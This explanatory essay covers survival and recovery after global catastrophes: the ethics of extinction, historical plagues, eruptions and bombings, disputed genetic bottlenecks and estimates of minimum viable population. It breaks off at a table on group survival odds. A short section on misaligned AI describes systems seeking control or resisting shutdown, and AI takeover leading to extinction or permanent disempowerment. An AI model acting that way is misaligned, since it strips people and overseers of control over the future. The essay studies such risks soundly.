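# Human survival and recovery after global catastrophes, and how AI catastrophes differ

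## What separates a survivable catastrophe from an irreversible one?

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage to human life across the world, whether or not people recover from it. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of everyone alive, but the world's governments, farms and factories carried on. The catastrophes that researchers now worry about most are larger, and people would cause most of them, including a nuclear war between great powers, a pandemic from an engineered virus, and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The number of deaths does not by itself determine whether the survivors could get back to a future worth having. A war might kill most of humanity and leave survivors whose descendants are rich and free, while a political or technological change might kill almost nobody and still permanently take away people's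 say in how they live.

### The basic terms

Civilizational collapse means a large and lasting loss of the government, industry, food supply and infrastructure that support today's population. If a nuclear war left scattered villages growing their own food, with no working states, power stations or fertilizer plants, civilization would have collapsed even with hundreds of millions of people still alive.

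Recovery means that survivors regain the population, technology and self-government needed for an open future, even if they don't restore their old institutions. On a continental scale, Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third of its people in the fourteenth century, although its society changed.

Extinction is the death of every human being. A war and famine that killed everyone except the people of one Pacific island would not be extinction. The islanders might still die out later if they were fewer than the minimum viable population, the smallest group that could repopulate without dying out from inbreeding or chance.

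Disempowerment means that humans remain alive but lose meaningful influence over the future. For example, governments and companies might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are faster and more reliable. Elections would still take place, but eventually no elected body could change what the systems do or replace them. People might still be healthy and well off.

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Hilary Greaves, 2023) describes a hypothetical oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live in very poor conditions. This is an example of lock-in, in which an arrangement of power or values becomes so stable that no one can later change it.

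The meaning of "extinction" is also disputed. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so Greaves is concerned with premature extinction. She also argues that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by other beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are intelligent and capable of well-being. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, objects that this way of talking hides a large disagreement. Two people can both say they oppose human extinction even if one would welcome a world of digital beings with no humans. If extinction has its plain meaning, the death of every human being, then such a replacement is extinction however well the successors do.

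### Severity and reversibility

A catastrophe's severity depends on how many people die, while its reversibility depends on whether the survivors can change course. The four cases below, three of them imaginary, show that the two are only weakly related.

| Case | Share of people killed | Can the survivors change course? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The influenza pandemic of 1918 | 1–5% | Yes | No |
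| A nuclear war whose survivors keep enough seed, tools and knowledge to rebuild over several centuries | 99% | Yes | No |
| A worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever remove | Few or none | No | Yes |
| A war or disease that leaves no one alive | 100% | There are no survivors | Yes |

The nuclear war in the table would be by far the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because the people who come after it could recover. If the survivors never got beyond subsistence farming, the same war with the same death toll would be an existential catastrophe.

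### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for why permanence matters so much, even next to billions of deaths, comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

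Parfit's reason has to do with time, since the death toll alone doesn't support his view. With about 8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds another 80 million. Parfit wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, five thousand years of civilization would take up about 0.4 seconds. The 80 million survivors of the 99% war could have descendants for the rest of that time. Torres cites an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years, which is more than 60,000 times the number alive now.

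Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would mourn the loss of future happiness. Others see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care instead about science, art and progress toward a just world. They would mourn the loss of future achievements in these areas, which Parfit expected to surpass those of the past. So someone can accept his conclusion without believing that it is good to create as many happy people as possible.

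Parfit's comparison works only if the surviving 1% have a decent chance of recovery. If they never rebuild, humanity also loses most of its billion years in the 99% war, and the two wars differ only in whether they leave a poor, thinly populated future or none. Parfit wrote only that the difference between the wars "may" be so great. Whether it is depends on facts such as how harvests fare and which skills survive, which a thought experiment can't settle.

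### The reply: the harm is in the deaths

Many philosophers reject an earlier step in the argument. They hold that extinction is bad mainly because the people alive at the time would suffer and die.

Torres frames the disagreement by separating two meanings of "extinction": Going Extinct, the process in which people die, and Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. If a catastrophe's death toll climbs over the course of a week, everyone agrees that things get worse as it climbs. A second article, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025), describes the two camps' views of the moment when the last person dies. Those who hold a "further-loss view", as Parfit did, think the badness rises sharply at that moment. Those who hold an "equivalence view", as Torres does, think it levels off, since nobody remains who could suffer from humanity's absence.

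The two camps disagree most sharply about extinction without killing. The utilitarian Jan Narveson saw nothing bad in humanity dying out because everyone freely decided not to have children. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a view close to Narveson's from a different moral theory. She considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it prevents people from being born, it ends rational life and civilization, it makes existing people suffer or die, and it traumatizes them. She judges these reasons by contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle no one could reasonably reject. On that test, only the suffering, deaths and trauma of existing people count. Her argument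 therefore excludes both the lost happiness that concerns utilitarians and the lost science and art that concern Parfit's other group.

Melinda Roberts (2025) concedes more in a newer form of the reply, *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* She considers the philosopher Jonathan Glover's imaginary pill, which gives everyone now alive the best life they could have but makes them all infertile. In her version, existing people have a well-being of 10 if everybody takes the pill. If many of them don't, existing people have a well-being of 8, but a great many future people also come to exist, at 10 each. Her opponent, Jeff McMahan, thinks that taking the pill makes things worse because of the good lives those future people would have had. Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter for their own sake and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it, but she denies that his conclusion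 follows. She suggests that a loss might count against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists at some time in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering would then count against the world that contains the child, while the happy life a child could have had would not count against a world where that child never exists.

Roberts argues that McMahan can't explain why extinction is so bad until he has ruled out her principle. She does not present this as a proof that extinction is harmless. If we apply her principle to Parfit's wars, the trillions of people who would never be born no longer count. The larger loss is then between peace and the war that kills 99% of people, as most people first assume.

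There are also answers to this reply. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) draw on Parfit's later argument that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. They add that possible people might have some claim on the living, though a weaker one than people who already exist. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity goes on, many of them horribly and early. The difference from extinction is that others will survive them, and it is hard to say what that is worth if only the deaths matter.

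Parfit was right about what most people would say. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put variations of his question to 1,251 members of the British public. In one version, with 80% killed instead of 99%, fewer than a quarter thought the greater difference was between 80% and everyone dying, according to The Psychologist. Still, in three surveys in the United States and China, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 70% of people thought extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than 10% thought it would be good. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

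The philosophical dispute remains open, but it matters less for catastrophes that leave people alive. The people in each generation under a permanent dictatorship do exist, so their losses count even on Roberts's principle. Greaves similarly observes that those who doubt that extinction is enormously bad will probably still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

### Kinds of existential catastrophe

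In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom called the worst outcomes at every scale "terminal". Death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence are terminal for a person, and genocide is terminal for a people. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom sorted these risks into "bangs", in which humanity dies out suddenly; "crunches", in which people live on but never develop much further; "shrieks", in which an advanced civilization arises in some narrow and undesirable form; and "whimpers", in which such a civilization gradually loses what made it valuable.

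Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) has a shorter list: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Ord uses "dystopia" to mean a world whose civilization is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

For AI in particular, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, name three endpoints:

- human extinction;
- irreversible civilizational collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization;
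- permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses both its influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic means of getting it back.

The last of these differs from Ord's dystopia because disempowered people could be numerous and prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on a value judgment about which kinds of influence matter and whose influence matters.

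These endpoints don't form a ladder. Extinction could come without a separate stage of collapse, and a society could rebuild its industry after a collapse while remaining permanently disempowered. Disempowerment could also arrive with no disaster at all. For that reason Sienicki and Sienicki split the total probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

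Here Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints after a civilization-scale catastrophe. The paper gives no numbers, but if, for illustration, the chance of such a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 90%, the first part is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Better food stores or seed banks might raise Q and shrink that part. They would do little about a slow transfer of authority in which nobody goes hungry, which the other part covers.

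It is also hard to establish that a catastrophe's effects are permanent. A society that is still poor 200 years after a war may yet recover, and a regime that looks unshakeable may fall in a generation. Greaves notes that people living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain whether it was permanent. They could, however, have evidence about why every route to recovery is closed, which a death toll can't provide. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for this kind of evidence before anyone calls a collapse irreversible.

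### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. Many aims are easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system might seek control over its surroundings, or resist being switched off, to achieve an ordinary goal.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. It could end in extinction, or it could leave billions of people alive with no way to take power back, so estimates have to treat the death toll separately from the loss of power.

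## What does history show about recovery from mass death and collapse?

Several disasters in recorded history killed at least a quarter of a region's people. Most of those regions eventually regained their earlier population, though it took anywhere from a few years to centuries. In this table, "recovery" means only that population or output returned to its earlier level, because historians can count people and harvests more easily than they can measure freedom or skill.

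| Disaster | Area | Share of people killed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Black Death, 1347–52 | Europe and the Middle East | 30–50% | About 150 years for the average European city |
| Epidemics and conquest after 1492 | The Americas | About 90% by 1600 | About 350 years for the total population, mostly through immigration |
| The Laki eruption, 1783 | Iceland | 20–25% | About 40 years |
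| The Tambora eruption, 1815 | Sumbawa, in today's Indonesia; harvests failed as far away as Europe | Over a quarter on Sumbawa; a tiny share in Europe | Two or three years for European harvests; far longer on Sumbawa |
| The Paraguayan War, 1864–70 | Paraguay | Estimates run from under 20% to nearly 70% | About 30 years |
| The atomic bombs, 1945 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | About 40% and 25% by the end of the year | About 20 years to rejoin their pre-war growth trends |

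Most of the older death tolls are reconstructions from partial records. The figure for the Americas is especially uncertain because it depends on the size of the population in 1492, which nobody counted.

### Plague in Europe and epidemics in the Americas

Plague reached Sicily in October 1347 on ships from the Crimea. At first it made the survivors poorer. Crops went unharvested, prices soared, and the real wages of English workers fell by about 20% in two years, according to *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020). The disease kept coming back, so the population of many areas went on shrinking until about 1450.

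Cities recovered slowly from the Black Death. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) studied 165 cities in *Pandemics and Cities*. A city that lost 10% of its people to the plague was still 8.7% smaller in 1400, about half a century later, but the average city had recovered by 1500. Ports, river towns and members of trading networks such as the Hanseatic League grew fastest. Most of the new residents had moved from elsewhere, so part of the cities' recovery came from population losses in other places.

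Mass death has two opposing effects on the survivors' incomes. Fewer workers share the same land and tools, so each can produce more. But markets also shrink, trade becomes more expensive, and people specialize less. In northern Italy the first effect was stronger, and wages and income per head rose over the next fifty years. Spain was thinly settled and already had more land than its people could work. Its income per head fell until the end of the century, even though it lost a smaller share of its people than many other regions.

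The plague was also unusual because it killed people but left fields, livestock, buildings and roads intact. Jedwab and colleagues call it a comparatively "pure" demographic shock for this reason. A survivor in 1353 could move onto a dead neighbour's farm and plough it with the neighbour's oxen. Survivors of a disaster that also ruined farmland or machinery would inherit much less.

The peoples of the Americas suffered a far larger loss and had much less chance to rebuild. Perhaps 60 million people lived there in 1492. Smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe and Africa caused most of the deaths, often in populations already weakened by war, forced labour and hunger. The epidemics came in waves. Central Mexico had terrible ones in 1520, 1545 and 1576, so each generation faced a new epidemic before it had replaced the people lost in the last one.

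A region's population can recover even if the societies that lived there do not. By about 1850 the Americas again had some 60 million inhabitants, but most of them were descendants of Europeans and of the Africans whom Europeans had enslaved. The Taíno of Hispaniola, the first large society Columbus met, had lost their land and self-government within a couple of generations. Many people in the Caribbean today have Taíno ancestors, but Taíno society never regained control of its own future.

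### Eruptions and a war

The Laki fissure in Iceland erupted for eight months from June 1783. Its gases poisoned the pastures, and around half the island's cattle and three quarters of its sheep died. The famine that followed killed about 10,000 of Iceland's 50,000 people. The population passed 50,000 again in the 1820s.

Tambora erupted in April 1815 and buried the fields of Sumbawa in ash. A nineteenth-century estimate put the island's losses at about 48,000 dead out of 170,000, most from hunger, with another 36,000 leaving. Sulfate particles from the eruption also reached the stratosphere and cooled much of the world the following year. Snow fell in New England in June 1816. Grain prices rose sharply in western Europe, and hungry crowds rioted. Better harvests ended the crisis there within two or three years. This event came closer than any other in the table to a worldwide failure of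 food production, but the shortages were brief and uneven across regions.

Paraguay's war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay may have been the deadliest for any modern nation. The highest estimates of its losses rely on a disputed 1870 census, and the lowest rely on doubts about the size of its pre-war population. Many more men than women died among adults. The population returned to roughly its pre-war size by about 1900. Paraguay lost a great deal of territory but remained independent.

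### Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the other bombed cities

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, destroyed almost every structure within two kilometres of the city centre. The city government estimates that 140,000 people had died by the end of the year, out of about 350,000. Yet Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found from block-by-block records that the centre was again the city's main economic hub within five years.

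The atomic bombs came at the end of a campaign in which American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed almost half their buildings. Population figures for 303 cities make it possible to compare each city's growth during the war with its growth afterwards. A coefficient of 0 between the two would mean that wartime losses were permanent, and −1 would mean that cities made them up completely. After allowing for how fast each city had been growing before the war, the coefficient was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical bombed city had regained its size relative to other Japanese cities within 20 years. Government grants for rebuilding explain very little of this recovery. In the worst-hit cities, they added less than one percentage point to growth of between 55% and 96%.

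This is impressive, but it only shows what happened to the relative size of cities in a country that survived. About four in five of the 303 cities were almost untouched. Even in the cities with casualties, the average death toll was about 1%, and most of the missing people were refugees who could go home. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder tests because so many of their people died. Newcomers must have replaced many of the dead, and they came from places with food and working railways.

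Takeda and Yamagishi also asked why people went back to central Hiroshima in particular. Natural advantages such as altitude and access to water did not explain it. In their model, people and businesses return mainly to be near other people and businesses, so the centre could also have stayed empty if nobody expected others to return. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that official plans, surviving property rights, the tram network and popular talk of rebuilding may have tipped Hiroshima toward recovery. After a worldwide collapse, survivors might have much less reason to expect others to rebuild.

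### Places that never came back

Average recovery rates hide the cities that did not recover from the Black Death. The English city of Winchester had between 5,000 and 8,000 people before the plague but only 3,000 in 1377, and it did not regain its old size in the centuries that followed. Narbonne, in southern France, shrank to insignificance. Since a city's death rate had little to do with its size or trade, bad luck in 1348 can't fully explain such declines. Migrants could choose among half-empty cities, and they preferred those with better trade routes.

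The Maya cities of the southern lowlands, in present-day Guatemala and neighbouring countries, emptied over roughly 150 years from about 800 CE. Droughts came repeatedly, wars grew worse, and the reservoirs people relied on in the dry season took organized labour to maintain. Trade moved to the coasts. Forest covered most of the cities, and much of the area was still thinly settled a thousand years later. But other Maya cities flourished farther north, and several million people speak Mayan languages today.

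The Norse colony in Greenland disappeared. It probably never had more than about 3,000 people, who raised livestock near the limit of where that was possible and traded walrus ivory to Europe for goods they couldn't make. As the climate cooled and the ivory trade declined, the smaller of its two settlements emptied in the fourteenth century and the larger in the fifteenth. Some of the last inhabitants may have sailed away. Inuit hunters survived in Greenland through the same cold centuries because they could get food from the sea ice.

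The kingdom of Tambora, on the volcano's slopes, vanished along with its language. It was small, like Norse Greenland, and the eruption reached all of it at once. The Maya lowlands and the Taíno had far more people, but they suffered repeated disasters, and the Taíno also lost their land to people strong enough to keep it. In all these cases, a high death toll mattered less than whether the survivors still had somewhere to make a living and were free to use it.

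### Who loses when a state collapses?

Many famous collapses destroyed a state but left most of its people alive. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, makes this point in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which draws on the history of more than 400 societies over about 5,000 years. Kemp calls states and empires "Goliaths", hierarchies in which a few people use force to control everyone else's labour. When a Goliath falls, it loses its court, army and great monuments, which are what archaeologists notice most easily. Villagers may keep farming and no longer pay taxes. Kemp cites skeletal evidence that people became taller and healthier after the western Roman Empire fell.

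The fall of Rome was also partial in a geographical sense, since the eastern half of the empire lasted for another thousand years.

The skeletons are evidence that a collapse isn't bad for everyone, but they don't show that it was good for the people who lived through it. If war and disease kill many people, the survivors have more land and meat each, as some did after the Black Death. Height measures how well later generations ate, not how many people died in the collapse. Roman Britain lost its towns, coinage and wheel-made pottery for generations, whatever happened to diets. Even the higher wages after the plague may overstate the gain. Jedwab and colleagues report a dispute over whether farm labourers could find work on enough days of the year to benefit.

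Kemp expects a future collapse to be global and much worse for ordinary people than earlier ones. Peasants in earlier collapses could fall back on their own fields, while most people now do specialized work and depend on supplies from far away. Modern states also have nuclear weapons.

### Did humanity nearly die out in the deep past?

Researchers have proposed two episodes in which humanity recovered from a few thousand survivors worldwide. Either would be far better evidence about extinction than any medieval plague, but the evidence for both has weakened.

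The first would have happened long before *Homo sapiens* existed. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (Hu et al., 2023) used the genomes of 3,154 living people to estimate the size of ancestral populations. It concluded that the population ancestral to modern humans shrank to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that size for about 117,000 years. The total population would have been larger, since it also included children and adults who left no descendants.

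The method uses the site frequency spectrum, a tally of how many genetic variants occur in just one of the sampled genomes, how many in two, and so on. Past changes in population size affect this tally, so a computer can search for the population history that fits it best. But very different histories can produce almost the same tally.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, showed how this could produce a false result. They invented a population history with only a mild decline, chosen so that its tally closely resembled the one from the severe bottleneck, and gave data from it to three programs. Two found roughly the right answer, but FitCoal, the program Hu and colleagues had used, reported a severe bottleneck that was not in the invented history.

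Deng and colleagues also found it strange that the original result appeared in African genomes but not in others. Africans and non-Africans had the same ancestors 900,000 years ago, so both groups should carry traces of any bottleneck at that time. In a separate test, Cousins and Durvasula (*Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, 2025) found that the bottleneck model fitted the data worse than a similar model without a bottleneck.

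The bottleneck's defenders replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They ran ten billion simulations, and FitCoal's expected tallies matched the results in 194 of 215 categories, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). The tool Deng and colleagues had used to build their imaginary history was much less exact. FitCoal also found the bottleneck in simulated data that contained one, and the team now sees no significant difference between African and non-African genomes.

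The reply removes one objection and weakens another, but showing that a method can detect a real bottleneck doesn't show that it won't report a false one. The fossils don't settle the matter either. Zhou and colleagues point to a gap in the African record, while Chris Stringer, a specialist in human evolution, says in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that several sites show human occupation during the supposed crash. The crash may instead have been regional. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* describes modern humans as descending from two populations that separated and later mixed, and infers a sharp bottleneck in only one of them, which would have left the other population safe.

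The second proposed near-extinction followed the eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Toba threw out around a thousand times as much material as Pinatubo did in 1991, the largest eruption of recent decades, and some researchers argued that the resulting "volcanic winter" almost wiped out *Homo sapiens*. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, tested this idea at Lake Chala in eastern Africa, where the mud forms one dark and one light layer each year. Just above the Toba ash, they found signs of modest cooling and a sharp drought, which lasted less than two years.

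*Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence that people lived in northern India, much closer to the volcano, both before and after the eruption. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* reports a gap in the occupation of south-eastern Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago and suggests that Toba could have contributed to a local extinction, though a gap that long could have many other causes.

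A later and smaller eruption in Japan, 7,300 years ago, shows that such effects can be uneven. According to *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan*, the population collapsed right beside the volcano, while some other groups nearby grew.

Toba probably never reduced the human population to a handful of survivors, so it is poor evidence that humanity could recover from so few. It is better evidence that a single eruption is unlikely to wipe out people spread over several continents.

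### What past survival can prove

Anyone who looks back at human history will find that humanity survived, even if survival was extremely unlikely, because extinction would have left nobody to look back. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions observers need to exist also filter the evidence they can see.

Suppose there are two kinds of world. The chance of natural extinction every 10,000 years is 1% in the safe kind and 50% in the dangerous kind. Over 200,000 years, people in a safe world have an 82% chance of surviving, while people in a dangerous world have less than a one-in-a-million chance. A visitor from another planet who found people still alive then could be almost sure that their world was safe. The people themselves should be more cautious, because anyone alive to look back, in either kind of world, would see an unbroken record of survival.

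Researchers disagree about how much more cautious to be. Our long survival may still be some evidence that the risk of extinction is low, because if the risk were high, most people who ever wondered about it would live early in human history. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction had been as high as 1 in 870,000, it would have had only about a one in ten chance of lasting that long.

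The selection effect does not bias all of the evidence. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions since 1500, and people would have been around to record the other extinctions too. Evidence from regional disasters is also unaffected, because historians in China could have written about the Black Death even if it had killed everyone in Europe.

A long record of surviving natural hazards provides very little evidence about dangers that people have recently created. Nuclear weapons, for example, have existed only since 1945. If a human-made catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 44% chance of it not happening in 81 years.

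### From regional disasters to a global one

Almost every recovery above had help from outside the disaster area, which is probably a more important reason for caution about the historical record than the subtler selection effect. Migrants refilled the plague cities, Iceland kept its trade with Denmark, and Hiroshima drew on the rest of Japan. The smoke from one burning city was also far too little to damage harvests worldwide. When outsiders took the land instead of helping, as in the Americas, they still brought crops, tools and people, and population numbers recovered even though the original societies did not. A catastrophe that struck every continent in the same year would leave no outsiders to help or resettle the land.

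Food supply is the other large difference. Only about a tenth of Europeans lived in towns when the plague arrived, and most of the rest knew how to grow what they ate. Today more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities, and only about a quarter of the world's workers farm. Many farmers buy their seed, fuel and fertilizer from distant factories.

Some changes since 1347 would help the survivors of a modern catastrophe. They would know what causes infectious disease and have libraries and crops from every continent. The world also has far more people now. A catastrophe that killed 90% of humanity would leave about 800 million, roughly as many as were alive in 1750. That would still be a large population biologically, though whether it could restart industry is a separate question.

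History gives strong evidence that a region can survive the death of a third or even half of its people, and that its population usually recovers within a couple of centuries if the survivors keep their land and their neighbours. But there is no recorded case of most of the world losing its food and its trade at the same time. The bad summer of 1816 affected several continents but soon passed, and the influenza of 1918 reached almost everywhere but was far less deadly than the plague. The case for recovery from a much worse global shock therefore has to rest mainly on what is known about food, the number of survivors and their skills. The regional disasters are encouraging but weaker evidence.

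## How few survivors would be enough to save the species?

A few hundred people living near one another could probably keep humanity going if they had enough food and no disaster struck them all at once. A catastrophe that left 800 of today's 8 billion people alive would have killed 99.99999% of humanity. The risk of extinction therefore depends less on how many people survive the first day than on whether the survivors can feed themselves, find each other and get through the next few decades.

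### The minimum viable population

The size of the smallest group that could repopulate the world depends partly on how much risk of extinction is acceptable. A common standard, which appears in the University of Maryland's *"Minimum Viable Population" (MVP)*, is a 95% chance of surviving for 100 years. Better odds require more people.

Estimates also differ because they cover different dangers. Many cover only inbreeding. In a small group, relatives eventually have children together, and those children are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents. Geneticists measure this danger with the "effective" population size, which is usually well below the actual number of people because some people have no children and others have many. Scientific American, for instance, reports an effective size of 18,500 and an actual population of about 55,500 for human ancestors 1.2 million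 years ago.

Conservationists often aim for an effective population size of 50 to avoid inbreeding, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety for a species to adapt to new conditions. According to The Conversation, an effective size of 50 would take 250 to 500 people, and an effective size of 500 would take 2,500 to 5,000.

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumes a lower reference point of only 100 people, who could start again if they lived close together in a healthy enough environment. He bases this on genetic studies suggesting that groups of about 70 people settled both Polynesia and the New World. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any founding party that starved left no descendants for geneticists to study, and the parties that succeeded already knew how to live off the land and sea.

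Careful planning could also keep the number low. Live Science describes an estimate that a starship with a starting crew of 98 could maintain a healthy population, but only if the crew were 49 unrelated couples and someone restricted who had children with whom. A follow-up study suggested that 500 would be safer.

Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people for the minimum number of survivors, with a reasonable balance of men and women. She points out that a smaller group isn't certain to die out. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly. Unlike the last few hundred people on Earth, though, those 350 lived among millions of other Europeans,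 with farms and markets.

For the first few generations, inbreeding is probably a smaller danger than famine or disease. A population that has just shrunk keeps much of its genetic variety for a while, but one failed harvest or epidemic could kill 300 people in a year. The range of 100 to 1,000 is best understood as a genetic minimum, and a group of that size would also need good luck to survive other dangers.

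### Three catastrophes of increasing severity

Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and asks whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation. In each case she supposes that civilization collapses, meaning that nearly all the world's industrial farms, water and power systems, transport, telecommunications and governments produce little or nothing for more than six months. She doesn't estimate how likely the catastrophes themselves are.

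| Killed at once | Left alive at first | Other damage | Example | Left alive after the hardest years | Her verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | A pandemic | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | A nuclear war | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
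| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | A war with nuclear and biological weapons | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

These verdicts are Rodriguez's personal judgments. She spent ten hours or less on each underlying question and calls the work a first step.

In all three cases, the survivors would start with whatever the dead left behind, including grain, tinned food, medicines, tools, fuel and books. Rodriguez calls the time these supplies would last the "grace period", a term she takes from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. People who had never farmed or fished could use this time to learn.

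The length of the grace period depends mainly on how many people share the supplies. Four billion survivors would use them up in several months to a year. Rodriguez expects armed groups to seize what they can, and most of the 4 billion to die of violence or hunger until perhaps 10 to 100 million are left. The remaining supplies could then last from one year to ten or more. For the nuclear war, she assumes the fighting destroys 55% of all supplies, because about that share of people live in nuclear-armed countries or their allies, and she again estimates a year to a decade. If only 800,000 people survived, there would in theory be enough grain for centuries, so how long the supplies lasted would depend on how quickly food and fuel spoil.

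Rodriguez stresses that these figures are very rough, and her readers found reasons they could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Her source counts world food stocks at the end of the year, but just before the northern harvest they are only about half as large. Petrol may also go bad within six months. On the other hand, she left out farm animals, which include about a billion cattle.

Rodriguez doubts that a pandemic that killed half of humanity would make civilization collapse everywhere, since the remaining 4 billion people would still have undamaged farms and power stations. If it did collapse, many survivors would already know how to grow their own food, because between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming. Even if half of these farmers died and only a tenth of the rest could carry on without outside supplies, at least 50 million people would remain.

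One reader thought a collapse made no sense in this case, because half as many people need half as much food, they could farm the better half of the land, and the Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor. Another reader replied that workers might stay home if a disease seemed likely to kill half of them, and that soldiers could not replace them all. They disagreed about whether industry would stop, which would still be far short of extinction.

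**Ninety percent dead.** Rodriguez expects ordinary farming to fail across most of the Northern Hemisphere after a nuclear war, but to remain possible in Australia, New Zealand and perhaps parts of South America and central Africa. Elsewhere, people would need stored food, fishing or hardier crops until the climate recovered, which she expects to take at most ten years.

Radioactive fallout would kill many people but leave large areas habitable. A 1983 study found that fallout from a war using 10,000 megatons of bombs could kill any adult across about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian arsenals now hold about a quarter as much explosive power, so Rodriguez scales the area down to 7.5%. Abandoned nuclear reactors might also melt down, but Australia, for example, has only one.

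One reader took "very unlikely" to mean a 1% to 10% chance and thought that was too high, because the world of 1750 supported as many people with much poorer crops.

If all but one in ten thousand people died, the 800,000 survivors might be so scattered that no group would be large enough to last. If they lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each of the 80,000 bands would have to search an area about the size of the English county of Oxfordshire to find another. Groups of 100 would have to search an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez expects that rivers, roads and abandoned cities would draw people to the same places, and that some would use cars, radios or fires on high ground to find each other.

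Rodriguez's estimate ignores mountains and oceans and assumes that the groups want to meet. After a war with biological weapons, they might avoid strangers for fear of infection. She thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all keep avoiding strangers for a generation, because larger communities can divide up work and would have much to offer newcomers. She expects droughts, storms and disease to reduce the population to tens of thousands over the following decades, but not to zero.

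Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of initial survivors falls below a threshold between 8,000 and 80,000, even if infrastructure and the climate are undamaged. That threshold is far above the genetic minimum because the survivors would be scattered, and many groups would fail for reasons unrelated to inbreeding.

### The arithmetic of many groups

Suppose that the survivors live in n separate groups, each with the same chance p of dying out, independently of the others. The chance that they all die out is then p^n. Rodriguez uses this formula to work out how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. The table below divides 8 million survivors, or 0.1% of humanity, into groups of different sizes and gives every group a 99% chance of dying out.

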